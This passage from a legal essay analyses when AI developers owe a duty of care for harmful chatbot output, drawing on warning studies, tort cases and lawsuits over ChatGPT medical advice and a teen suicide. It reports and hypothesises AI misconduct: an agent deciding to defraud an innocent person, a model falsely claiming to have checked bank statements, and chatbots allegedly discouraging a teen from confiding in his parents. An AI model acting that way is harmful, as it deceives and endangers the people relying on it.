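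Goldman, also a law professor, thinks the case was too weak to reveal much, but notes that if warnings alone can defeat a defamation claim, there is little point in bringing one. The court did not hold that they can. A warning that confirms an experienced journalist's suspicions is different from one that a decorator reads above a plain and plausible answer.

Volokh argues that people can take a statement seriously even when they know it may be wrong. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk*, he writes that repeating an accusation as a rumour is still defamatory, even though calling it a rumour warns people that it may be false. He also quotes OpenAI's statement in its GPT-4 technical report that invented answers can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users learn to trust it.

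The comparison with rumours only partly helps the decorator. The victim of a rumour cannot control whether readers are gullible, but the decorator was the reader, so her gullibility counts against her. Volokh's point about trust applies equally to both cases, since a user who has received many good answers has a reason to believe the next one.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh considers the best counterargument, which is that a chatbot's answer can be a useful starting point for research and the threat of liability might deprive people of it. He accepts that this would be a real loss, but expects many users to stop at the first answer, particularly when they have little at stake. The decorator had more at stake, but may not have realised how much.

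Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, propose a compromise for defamation. They think some invented answers are unavoidable, so the law should allow for them. Developers would have to warn users how common such errors are and keep search records for a limited time so that people could prove harm to their reputations. A developer that did both would be treated as a distributor, like a bookshop, which is generally liable only if it knew or should have known about the defamatory material. Users who carelessly spread a chatbot's falsehoods would be treated like bad journalists.

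The duty to keep records would also help outside defamation. If the decorator had deleted her conversation, the developer's copy might be the only proof of the answer she received. She would learn more from a warning about how common errors are than from "can make mistakes", especially if it gave the error rate for tax questions. But the law should not give developers much protection in return for a warning until it is known whether warnings change what people do.

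### Do warnings work?

Most people already know that chatbots make mistakes. In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 Americans for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). They found that 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked its output at least some of the time. People may overstate how often they check, and someone who checks some answers can still miss one that is wrong.

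*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis the student had not chosen. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

The title overstates that result. The margin of error was wide enough to include a substantial effect in either direction. The students also seldom took the advice even without a warning, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. People with no training in the subject might respond differently.

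A larger experiment produced a more mixed result. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two pictures of jars. Participants answered on their own, read advice from GPT-4o that might be right or wrong, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer encouraging them to verify the advice. Others saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a third group had to work out the answer from what the advice implied.

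These measures made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally less likely to follow good advice too. Only the disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. A warning that makes people distrust all advice may prevent some losses but cause others, for instance if the decorator ignores a correct answer that she does owe tax.

People are poor at noticing that an adviser is unreliable unless someone tells them when it has been wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026), participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation trusted the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and the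 consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, which the researchers treat as no real difference.

The questions were deliberately hard. In an earlier test, people choosing between two options got only 47% right, so they had little knowledge to help them resist a bad argument. Ordinary chatbots also are not designed to argue for wrong answers. The experiment therefore does not measure how often chatbots mislead people, but its conditions resemble the decorator's in an important way, because she did not know the tax rule and got no feedback until a bill arrived two years later.

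*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found in an experiment on searching for information that trusting a chatbot helps people when it is right and hurts them when it is wrong. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that a disclaimer could increase trust, because some users take it as a sign of honesty.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments of this kind and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Describing where a system tends to fail worked better, as did citing sources, apparently because citations made answers easier to check. Explanations alone could make matters worse by increasing reliance on right and wrong answers alike. The reviewers caution that few studies measured whether people had become sceptical or had checked anything, so the reasons for these effects remain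 uncertain.

### Disclaimers inside the answers

A warning can also appear in the answer itself, where users are more likely to read it. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked a series of models the same 500 medical questions, three times each. They looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the share kept falling in each later year.

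The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers recommended consulting a medical professional. The two results are compatible, because a model can stop describing its own limits and still recommend seeing a doctor. Neither study covers the models in use at the end of 2026.

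An answer can include a referral and still be unsafe. In the symptom case, the reply suggests seeing a doctor if the chest pain lasts until Monday. This would count as a referral on Reis and colleagues' scale, but the advice to wait is what harms the man.

In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and use the products more. Companies may also have more innocent reasons for dropping them. Respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey disliked general warnings, and Sharma and colleagues found that models that interpreted medical images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. But if a company's records showed that it had removed warnings to increase trust, it would struggle to argue that users were foolish to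 trust it.

### Relying on an adviser that is usually right

Whether the decorator should have checked depends on the chance and cost of an error and the cost of checking. Suppose the chatbot gets 99% of tax questions right, and looking up the rule would take time worth $5 to her. If a wrong answer would cost her $200, not checking costs her $2 on average, and she can reasonably skip the check. If a wrong answer would cost her $9,000, not checking costs her $90 on average, and she should look up the rule.

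That is a strong argument against her, because a trader can see that a mistake about sales tax will affect every invoice. But it weakens as models improve, because it becomes more reasonable to ignore a notice that gives the same warning about every answer. If the chatbot were right 99.99% of the time and $9,000 were at stake, not checking would cost her 90 cents on average, so relying on the answer would be sensible.

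The calculation also depends on the model's error rate for tax questions and the recent change to this threshold, and nobody has told her about either. "Check important info" leaves her to work out which answers are dangerous, although the developer is better placed to know which subjects its model gets wrong. If the reply had warned that sales tax thresholds change often and linked to the official page, she would have had little excuse for not checking it.

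A user's failure to check a model's advice does not show that the developer had no reason to check it. If a million users ask about a threshold that has changed, and each spends $5 checking the answer, the total cost is $5 million. The developer can look up the new figure once and correct every later answer. Users are better placed to check facts about themselves, such as their turnover. A general notice that shifts all the checking to users therefore leaves them to check facts that the developer could check at a lower total cost.

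The surveyors in *Smith v Eric S Bush* knew that about 90% of house buyers relied on the lender's valuation, despite warnings to get their own survey, and this counted against them. A court could reason the same way about a developer that knows users act on its chatbot's answers. But many buyers could not afford a second survey, whereas the decorator could have checked the answer in a few minutes.

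A court can reduce damages for the user's own carelessness, as it did with the building society's damages in *Grant Thornton*. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects the result in AI cases to depend largely on whether the user was acting commercially and how far they verified the output. If the developer owed the decorator a duty and its disclaimer failed the reasonableness test, a judge who held her one-third responsible would reduce a $9,000 award to $6,000.

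## Advice that leads to bodily injury

Like the decorator, the man in the symptom case believed a chatbot's answer without checking it, but his claim is stronger because he suffered a heart attack rather than a tax bill. In England, a developer cannot use a disclaimer to exclude liability for bodily injuries that its negligence causes. Judges in common-law countries are also more willing to find a duty of care in such cases, because the main reason for refusing one is much weaker when careless words cause bodily injury.

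### Why injuries are easier to predict

A wrong answer about chest pain usually injures only the person who asked. The harm happens within hours or days, and it depends on the state of the person's heart rather than on how much money they stake. Their employer may lose money while they recover, but courts seldom compensate pure economic loss of this kind. Nobody can predict what a particular heart injury will cost, but juries and insurers routinely put figures on injuries.

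The total can still be very large. Suppose a million users a year describe symptoms like his, 2% of them are having a heart attack, and the model wrongly reassures 1% of those, or 200 people. If half of them stay at home because of the answer, and each suffers $500,000 in harm, the developer faces $50 million in claims. That is $50 for every conversation about such symptoms, compared with ten cents per answer in the earlier example of financial advice. But the developer could estimate the figure from its own tests and medical statistics, much as a drug company estimates its liability for side effects.

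When a claimant has been physically injured, the defendant usually has to explain why the ordinary duty to avoid hurting people should not apply, whereas a claimant who has lost only money has to show why the defendant owed a duty at all.

### A wider rule for physical harm

Section 311 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts covers careless statements that lead to injury. It has far fewer requirements than section 552, which covers financial loss.

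| | Section 552 (financial loss) | Section 311 (physical harm) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be liable | Someone who supplies information in business, or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest | Anyone who carelessly gives false information |
| Who may sue | One of a limited group that the information was meant to guide | The listener, or anyone the speaker should expect the listener's action to endanger |
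| Who must have relied on it | The claimant | Whoever received the information and acted on it |

Under section 311, a speaker can be careless in checking information or in "the manner in which it is communicated". The second matters for chatbots because an answer might be statistically correct and still be communicated carelessly. Indigestion may well be the most common cause of chest discomfort after lunch, but it would be careless to tell a fifty-year-old with an aching jaw that indigestion is the most likely explanation without mentioning his heart.

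In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School Dist*, Chin (1997) applied this rule for the Supreme Court of California. Officials in three school districts had written glowing references for a former employee, one of which recommended him "for any position". According to the complaint, the officials knew he had been accused of sexual misconduct with pupils and left this out. Another school hired him as vice-principal, and a 13-year-old pupil, Randi W., alleged that he sexually assaulted her there. The officials asked the court to dismiss her claim, arguing that they owed her no duty, so the judges assumed that her unproven allegations were true.

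In 1990, the court had already applied section 311 to a parole officer who gave a woman information about the parolee who later killed her. The officer did not have to volunteer anything, but that "does not entitle one to speak falsely". In *Randi W.*, the court extended the rule to people who never received the information. It held that someone who writes a reference must not misrepresent the facts if doing so would create a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury to others. The girl did not need to have read the references, because the school had relied on them.

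The officials warned that employers would stop writing references, or would confirm only job titles and dates. Chin took this seriously enough to limit the duty, holding that the interest in candid references prevails and the writer owes outsiders nothing if there is no physical injury and no special relationship. He thus accepted the threat to the supply of information as a good enough reason to leave financial losses uncompensated, but not physical injuries. Chin also pointed out that the officials could have avoided liability by disclosing everything relevant or declining to comment.

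A developer has similar alternatives. Its model could have told the man to call an ambulance, or refused to guess at the cause of his pain. The school officials allegedly knew about the accusations, whereas nobody at the developer had read the man's message. But under California's approach, judges deciding whether a duty exists ask whether that general kind of carelessness is likely enough to cause that kind of harm, not whether the defendant could foresee one particular person's injury. Releasing a chatbot that people consult about their symptoms, without checking whether it recognises a heart attack, seems to meet that test. The man would therefore not need the redefinition of knowledge that Wills proposes.

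However, *Randi W.* concerned job references, and three of the seven judges dissented in part. The letter writers knew the person they were describing, and their readers had one obvious use for the letters. Other courts have been much less receptive to claims by people injured by published advice.

### The mushroom guide

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, alleging that the book gave misleading descriptions of the most deadly species.

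A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Sneed (1991) wrote that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate unless it takes on that task, as a magazine did when it tested a product and gave it a seal of approval. The readers argued that Putnam should at least have printed a warning that the book was incomplete. Sneed replied that Putnam could not know what to warn about without checking the contents, which the court had already held it had no duty to do.

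Concern for free speech influenced the result, because Sneed thought liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. Courts had also ruled against a nursing student who treated herself with a remedy from a textbook, and against people hurt in an explosion while following a book on metalworking. A Pennsylvania appeals court, in an opinion by Tamilia, also rejected a claim against the publisher of *The Last Chance Diet* by the family of a woman who died in 1977 while following the book's liquid protein diet.

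The fear of indeterminate liability has some force in these cases, even though the harm was physical. The judge in the metalworking case mentioned "potentially unlimited liability", according to *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), an article from the free speech group FIRE. A publisher does not know who will read a book or what they will do with it twenty years later.

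The mushroom case is a weaker precedent for AI developers than it first appears. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the text. A developer trains the model that composes the answer, and so resembles an author more than a bookseller. But some of Sneed's language is broader and would protect authors too, since he declined to extend negligence to the ideas and expression in a book. The federal court was also applying California law, on which the California Supreme Court has the last word. Sneed did not discuss section 311, although that court had applied it in the parole case the year before.

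### Charts for pilots

The readers' best argument relied on earlier cases about aeronautical charts, which pilots use to navigate. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the same federal appeal court had held a chart maker liable after a crash. The chart showed the approach to an airport from above and from the side, at different scales, without making the difference obvious. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the company was liable even though the error came from a faulty government landing procedure that its chart had reproduced. Courts treated the charts as products, so a maker could be liable for a defect even if it had been careful.

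A chart and a mushroom guide both describe natural features for people doing something dangerous. Sneed distinguished them by calling a chart a highly technical tool, like a compass. He compared the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass, which he regarded as "pure thought and expression". He suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be comparable to a compass.

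The distinction is clear at the extremes but does not fit the mushroom guide very well. A description of a poisonous species lists facts about colour, shape and habitat, and the readers used those facts much as a pilot uses the height of a mountain. In *Brocklesby*, also, repeating someone else's mistake was no defence for the chart maker, although it was close to a complete defence for Putnam. A more convincing difference is that a pilot has to follow the chart, often within seconds and sometimes in cloud, whereas a reader has time to compare a guide with other sources.

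On that view, the symptom case is closer to the charts. The man could have looked elsewhere, but he had to decide quickly whether his pain was an emergency, and he could not check for himself what was causing it. An app that took his symptoms and displayed either "emergency" or "not an emergency" would closely resemble an instrument. It would be odd if the developer's legal position improved because its model gave the same answer in a friendly paragraph.

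### Five analogies

Bambauer's essay on duty collects the comparisons that judges might use. According to law professor Margot Kaminski's review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, Bambauer compares AI with published works, strangers and professional advisers. Bambauer also offers a "useful, if strained" comparison with "wandering precocious children", whose parents may be liable for failing to supervise them. The table applies these comparisons to the symptom case and separates search results from books.

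| The chatbot's answer is like | Why a court might think so | Result in the symptom case |
|---|---|---|
| A book | The harm comes from the meaning of words offered to the public | No duty, as with the mushroom guide |
| A search result | The company offers everyone the same general tool for finding information | No duty if the tool was working as intended |
| A remark from a stranger | People have little reason to trust strangers about their health | Usually no duty |
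| Advice from a professional | The service gives specialised advice on the user's own problem | A duty to advise as a competent professional would, by sending him to hospital |
| The act of a wandering child | The developer has released something unpredictable that it can supervise | A duty to look for recurring dangerous answers and correct them |

The man would probably win under either of the last two comparisons, because reasonable testing would have caught the error. He would probably lose under the others before a judge considered any evidence about the tests.

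The University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' summary of the essay, *Negligent AI Speech*, quotes Bambauer's view that courts should presume at first that AI output resembles "Google search results or mass media products". Tone quotes her explanation that people seldom sue over wrong information online because courts usually apply "buyer beware" unless someone has guaranteed its accuracy. But in her introduction on The Volokh Conspiracy, she warns that the old rules could turn out too broad, too narrow or both, depending on which comparison judges choose. She also notes that a few wealthy companies will produce much of the careless speech that used to come from billions of separate people, which makes supervision more practical than it was for the internet as a whole.

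### When the advice is a conversation

The presumption works well for general questions, such as what the symptoms of a heart attack are. But the man in the symptom case described his own symptoms. A medical encyclopaedia would probably have listed both heart attack and indigestion and left him to choose between them, whereas the chatbot's answer selected one for him.

Questions about whether the pain spread to his arm or whether he was short of breath might also have exposed the danger, and a book can't ask them. Search results are also a poor comparison, because they lead to pages that other people wrote. The reader can see whether the source is a hospital or an anonymous forum, and an injured reader may be able to sue whoever wrote the page.

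Tone accepts that a chatbot's extended exchanges go well beyond static information, but suggests treating the chatbot as a stranger. He relies on *Yania v. Bigan*, a 1959 Pennsylvania case in which a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a trench full of water. The visitor drowned, and the court found no duty because a sane adult can decide for himself whether to accept what he hears. That reasoning suits a dare better than a wrong answer, because the visitor could see the water, while the man was asking about something he could not see. False information removes part of what a person needs to decide sensibly. Section 311 does not exempt strangers either, although it is harder to show that relying on one was reasonable.

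Tone also argues that a newspaper can review every sentence before printing it, while a developer cannot review every answer. This is a good reason not to make developers pay for every mistake, but negligence law requires only reasonable care. Before releasing a model, a developer can give it descriptions of thousands of invented patients and count how often it misses a heart attack. Putnam would have needed a mushroom expert to check its mushroom book and different experts to check most of its others. Checking therefore costs the developer less per person protected.

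Bambauer proposes only a starting point, so it matters when a court would depart from it. According to the University of Florida summary, a court might find that developers owe a professional's duty if they build highly specialised systems for fields such as medicine. That would not help the man much, because he used a general chatbot, as many people with symptoms do. A better test is whether the user described his own condition and the reply told him what to do about it. This would cover the symptom case but not general questions.

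A duty of care would not have to hold a general chatbot to a doctor's standard, since a chatbot cannot examine a man with chest pressure and an aching jaw or record his heart rhythm. But recognising that those symptoms may be an emergency takes only first-aid knowledge. Comparing the developer to the parent of a wandering child describes its task better, because that comparison focuses on whether the company looked for dangerous patterns and dealt with them. If anything, it understates the developer's responsibility, because a developer, unlike a parent, designs what it supervises and sells access to it.

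### The pastor's lawsuit

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 22 July 2026 raises many of these questions. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old Florida pastor (no relation to the mushroom case), sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The account below comes from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), and no court has found any of it to be true.

Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, when it ran on GPT-4o. He had a long history of bowel and prostate trouble and felt that doctors had dismissed him. In October 2024 he asked about numbness in his thigh, and ChatGPT recommended seeing a healthcare provider. It made such recommendations less often as his questions became more personal. He uploaded X-rays and lab results, and ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and gave him a recovery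 plan.

In the summer of 2025 he described dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. The reply advised him to stay in his recliner and avoid too much movement, and suggested that his condition would become serious only after another eight to ten episodes. He followed this advice for a couple of weeks. On 13 July he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and the reply called it "not something dangerous". Hours later, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. His doctors said that immobility had probably caused them.

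The complaint makes eight claims:

- two for a defective product, based on its design and on inadequate warnings;
- two for negligence, on the same two grounds;
- one for negligence based on breaking California's laws on medical licensing;
- one for unfair business practices;
- one against Altman personally, for taking charge of safety work before the model's release and cutting it short;
- one for invasion of privacy.

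The negligence claims allege a duty to "all foreseeable users" to take reasonable care over design and warnings. Alleging a duty that broad would fail in most cases about financial loss, but it is normal in cases about physical injury. Winters does not claim negligent misrepresentation, which probably lets him avoid an argument over whether each reply was OpenAI's own statement. Omitting that claim also shifts attention from the words of the replies to how the company built and tested its model.

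A judge may not accept that separation. Tone describes a case in which a family sued over their daughter's suicide, blaming Netflix's recommendation system rather than the series she had watched. The court answered that "[w]ithout the content, there would be no claim". Winters has a better reply than the family did, because he is complaining about answers that OpenAI's own model wrote for him.

The licensing claim looks weaker. If it succeeded, the burden of proof would shift from Winters to OpenAI, which would have to show that it had taken due care. But one of the two laws he cites took effect in January 2026, almost six months after his embolism. The other, which forbids practising medicine without a licence, was in force at the time, though a court would have to decide whether it applies to a company whose software answers health questions.

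Causation will matter as much as duty. The advice to stay still could have helped cause Winters's clots, while the reassurance about his groin could at most have delayed treatment by hours. Winters also says that relatives urged him to see a doctor. OpenAI could use this to argue that he relied on the chatbot unreasonably, and he could use it to show how strongly the replies influenced him. The complaint acknowledges that the screen carried the usual notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, but calls it a "small, meager label".

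In a brief public response, OpenAI said that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). The latest step that news outlets have reported is the filing of the complaint. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes the lawsuit as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. That is doubtful, because a student's family had sued in May over an overdose that they blame on ChatGPT's advice about combining drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

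### Suicide cases

Parts of the Winters complaint seem to come from lawsuits over deaths, since it asks for damages that belong to a dead person's successors. The best known of those lawsuits is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, filed in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025. They claim wrongful death, a defective product and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

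The parents argue that OpenAI and Altman had a duty to build in protections for vulnerable users. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). This answer bears more on whether the company was careful and what caused the death than on whether it owed a duty. News reports so far mention no ruling on the duty.

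In a separate case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida refused in May 2025 to dismiss most of the claims against the chatbot company Character.AI, according to Bambauer's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. The ruling let the case continue but did not find the company liable.

These cases are only a partial guide to the symptom case. They mainly concern encouragement and emotional dependence, whereas the man received a wrong answer to a factual question. American courts have also been especially reluctant to hold speakers responsible for suicide. Tone notes that California's courts require "a very high degree of foreseeability" before doing so. A heart attack in a man who reports chest pressure is much easier to foresee.

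### The English view

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is more favourable to injured users than to those who lose money. According to the barrister Mandagere, it thinks the developer of a foundation model (a general model that other products can run on) may owe a duty where foreseeable use leads to foreseeable physical harm. When considering false statements, the Taskforce doubted that developers make any statements to users. That doubt matters less for physical injury, because the claimant can complain about a dangerous system without proving who made a statement.

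The symptom case closely fits the Taskforce's description. Because so many people ask chatbots about their symptoms, no developer could call the man's question an unexpected use. Developers can equally foresee that some of those people will be having a heart attack.

The Taskforce also considered a more specialised tool that reads medical scans. Its developer may owe a duty to patients if it knew, or should have known, that the tool probably made harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. No radiologist checked the chatbot's answer before it reached the man, so the chatbot's developer had less reason to expect that somebody would catch a mistake.

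Even if a duty of care exists, the injured person would have to prove that the developer was careless. The Taskforce expects courts to look at industry guidance, expert evidence, the data put into a system and the tests run on its output. A claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the error very hard to predict. That defence might work for a strange error that appeared only after a long and unusual conversation, but it would not work for bad advice given in response to a common description of a heart attack.

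Finally, he would have to show that the answer caused his injury. A developer might argue that its model acted too independently for the company to be responsible. The Taskforce compares a model with a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not break the chain of causation between a careless adult and the harm. If the developer should have kept a record of the conversation but did not, a court may judge the man's evidence generously and the developer's critically. He would still need a cardiologist to say how much heart damage prompt treatment would have prevented.

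## People who never used the model

The man in the symptom case chose to consult a chatbot, but the private lender and the cyclist never used one. Cardozo worried about claimants like them, whom nobody could list in advance. The law still treats the two very differently, because the lender lost money and the cyclist broke her spine.

### The lender who read the answer

The baker asked whether her business could afford a loan and didn't say that anyone else would read the reply. On those facts, the lender fails nearly every test that judges have applied to auditors. His claim would fail in New York because the developer had no dealings with him, and under section 552 because the developer did not know that the baker would show the assessment to lenders. English and Canadian judges would probably say that the answer was meant to help the baker decide whether to borrow. Only New Jersey's abandoned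 foreseeability test would help the lender, since borrowers predictably show lenders a favourable opinion of their finances.

The lender would have a better chance if the baker had asked for an assessment to send to private lenders for a $200,000 loan. Her message would then have stated the purpose, the kind of reader and the amount, which is roughly what the valuer knew about the second bank in the warehouse example. If the contents of a message count as the developer's knowledge, as Wills proposes, the lender has a respectable claim under section 552. It seems odd for so much to depend on a phrase that no employee read. Wiener made a similar complaint about auditors in 1983, but most American courts have accepted that degree of chance.

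The lender would still have to show that it was reasonable to rely on the assessment. A borrower can ask a chatbot the same question several times and forward only the most favorable reply. If a model wrongly approves a loan like this one time in twenty, ten independent attempts will produce at least one wrong approval about 40% of the time. An auditor's client cannot collect opinions so easily. The lender therefore had good reason to ask for the accounts themselves, whatever the developer knew about him.

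The developer's terms of use matter less here, because the lender never accepted them. A warning in the assessment could defeat his claim, as the heading on the bankers' letter defeated Hedley Byrne's claim, but only if the baker left the warning in when she forwarded the text.

### Customers the developer knows about

A deployer's customers have a stronger claim. If a bookkeeping company pays the developer for a model that tells its 5,000 bakery clients how much they can safely borrow, the bakeries have no contract with the developer. But the developer knows what sort of businesses they are, how they will use the answers and roughly how much they could lose. It can test the model on bakery accounts and charge for the risk, which is what the limits in section 552 allow an auditor to do.

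According to *AI liability clarified?*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a similar view of companies that build applications, which may owe duties when they know that customers will use their AI in a specific context. A developer that had only sold access to a general model, and knew nothing about bakeries or loans, would face much less risk of liability.

A bakery that lost money would normally sue the bookkeeping company first, as Moffatt sued Air Canada. A claim against the developer matters most when the deployer is insolvent or has limited its liability. Where liability is limited, judges may hesitate to allow the claim, because the bakery would be suing the developer to get around a limit it had agreed to with the bookkeeping company.

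### A model that commits fraud

The rules that defeat the lender's claim also protect a developer whose model does much worse than misread a debt. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Yale Journal on Regulation*) describes a hypothetical user who tells an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) to keep an online business profitable. The agent decides to cheat an innocent person out of money, and the developer had not taken due care before releasing it.

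The victim cannot easily sue the developer for deceit, because nobody there knew about the lie. The agent is not a legal person, so the victim cannot sue it either. A negligence claim fails because the victim lost only money and had no special relationship with the developer. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary doctrine puts the developer in the same position as the auditors in *Ultramares*.

Ramakrishnan uses the example of a famous stock trader who also trains parrots to show how little the rule on pure economic loss distinguishes between cases. One parrot escapes and makes intelligent-sounding remarks about the market, and somebody buys shares because of them and loses money. The trader owes that person nothing, even if the loss was entirely foreseeable. Most people would judge a company that releases a swindling agent more harshly than the parrot's owner, but the rule treats them alike.

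Ramakrishnan calls such a gap a "remedial black hole", meaning that almost everyone would expect the victim to have a remedy but the law offers none. Other examples involve no financial loss. A chatbot might hold sexualised conversations with a child and cause severe distress, or a shop's automated security system might lock in an innocent customer. Negligence law seldom covers distress alone, and most courts have not extended it to careless imprisonment.

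In the fraud example, the gap in liability may be smaller than it sounds. If the money went to the user's business, the victim could probably demand it back from the user, but that remedy is worthless if the user has vanished or spent the money.

One way to fill the gap would be to hold developers liable for their models as employers are liable for their employees. Ramakrishnan objects that courts would then have to decide whether the model was careless, when they should be examining the company's conduct. Suppose a model identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible. If it made the answer up, a court might call the model negligent. If the answer came from a faulty database that the developer supplied, the model might have acted reasonably, and the developer would escape this kind of liability for its own mistake.

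The objection is good where a model gives bad advice. It is weaker for fraud, since Ramakrishnan accepts that a court could fairly easily treat an agent as having intentions. But an employer's liability would not extend to other companies whose carelessness contributed, such as a firm the developer paid to test the model.

### The duty Ramakrishnan proposes

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to create and release models that behave in ways that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did the same. A developer whose model committed fraud would be liable only if the developer had been careless, for instance by failing to test the model for dishonesty.

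The proposal is deliberately narrower than a duty to avoid helping fraudsters. A duty that wide could apply to a programmer who teaches a teenager to code if the teenager later uses that skill to swindle people online. Ramakrishnan thinks claims against such teachers should be rare, whereas a developer has made both the agent and its tendency to misbehave.

Ramakrishnan also points out that many developers have promised governments that they will guard against this kind of behaviour. These promises are a weak basis for a duty to individuals, because a fraud victim has probably never heard of them. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this difficulty but argues that governments obtained the promises partly to protect such victims, and may have held back from regulating because developers had made them.

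New York's highest court, which decided *Ultramares*, provided better support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). It allowed a negligent supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. A dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely economic, but the majority emphasised that the bank knew, or should have known, of a special risk of fraud from the employee's past behaviour. If a bank must supervise a person it hired, a company should arguably take at least as much care with an agent it built. The comparison is strongest when the developer's own tests have already shown the model deceiving people.

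### Would the duty cover careless advice?

As the forwarded case stands, Ramakrishnan's duty does not help the lender, because a human adviser who mistook a debt for income would have made an honest mistake, not committed deceit or any other intentional wrong.

But some errors can also count as fraud. In the part of *Ultramares* that the auditors lost, Cardozo held that people who claim to know something they have never checked can be liable for fraud even if they believe it. Suppose the chatbot had written that it had compared the baker's accounts with her bank statements, although it had never opened the statements. A human accountant who wrote that could be liable for fraud, so Ramakrishnan's duty might apply to the developer. The lender would not need a special relationship either, since Ultramares could pursue its fraud claim without one. A duty designed for agents that commit fraud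 could therefore cover some of the everyday errors in which a model invents a source or claims to have made a check it never made.

Ramakrishnan would limit the duty to victims who reasonably relied on the falsehood, and leaves open whether it should ever extend further. One reason for caution is the risk of indeterminate liability. Under this limit, a professional lender who never asked for the accounts would probably lose the claim.

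The proposal also treats cases differently even when the developer did the same thing. For example, a developer might release an untested model that lies to one stranger and misreads accounts that another relies on. Cardozo could treat fraud more severely than carelessness because the defendants had different states of mind, but here the developer's state of mind is the same in both cases. A better justification is that an agent committing fraud usually picks its victims, which limits the number of possible claimants, while a mistaken assessment can harm anybody who later reads it.

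Ramakrishnan mentions a wider alternative, under which developers would have to guard against financial or emotional harm from behaviour that violates the clear safety expectations of consumers or outsiders. The lender would struggle to bring a successful claim under this version too, because someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes can hardly have a clear expectation that one has read a stranger's accounts correctly.

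A deployer's customers might have a stronger claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan considers a small business whose customer-service model makes an offer by mistake, and a customer who accepts it and loses money as a result. Ramakrishnan thinks that neither contract law nor agency law seems to make the business liable, which leaves a plausible case that the developer owes the customer a duty. *Moffatt* suggests that the customer may have a negligence claim against the business after all. Still, a mistaken offer is not an intentional wrong, so Ramakrishnan is evidently willing to consider some duties for innocent errors when the customer had good reason to rely on them.

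### Proving carelessness from the model's behaviour

A claimant who establishes a duty must still prove that the developer was careless, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan's second proposal would let a claim reach a jury if the claimant shows a clear malfunction. The jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction alone, without expert evidence, but would not have to. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken care.

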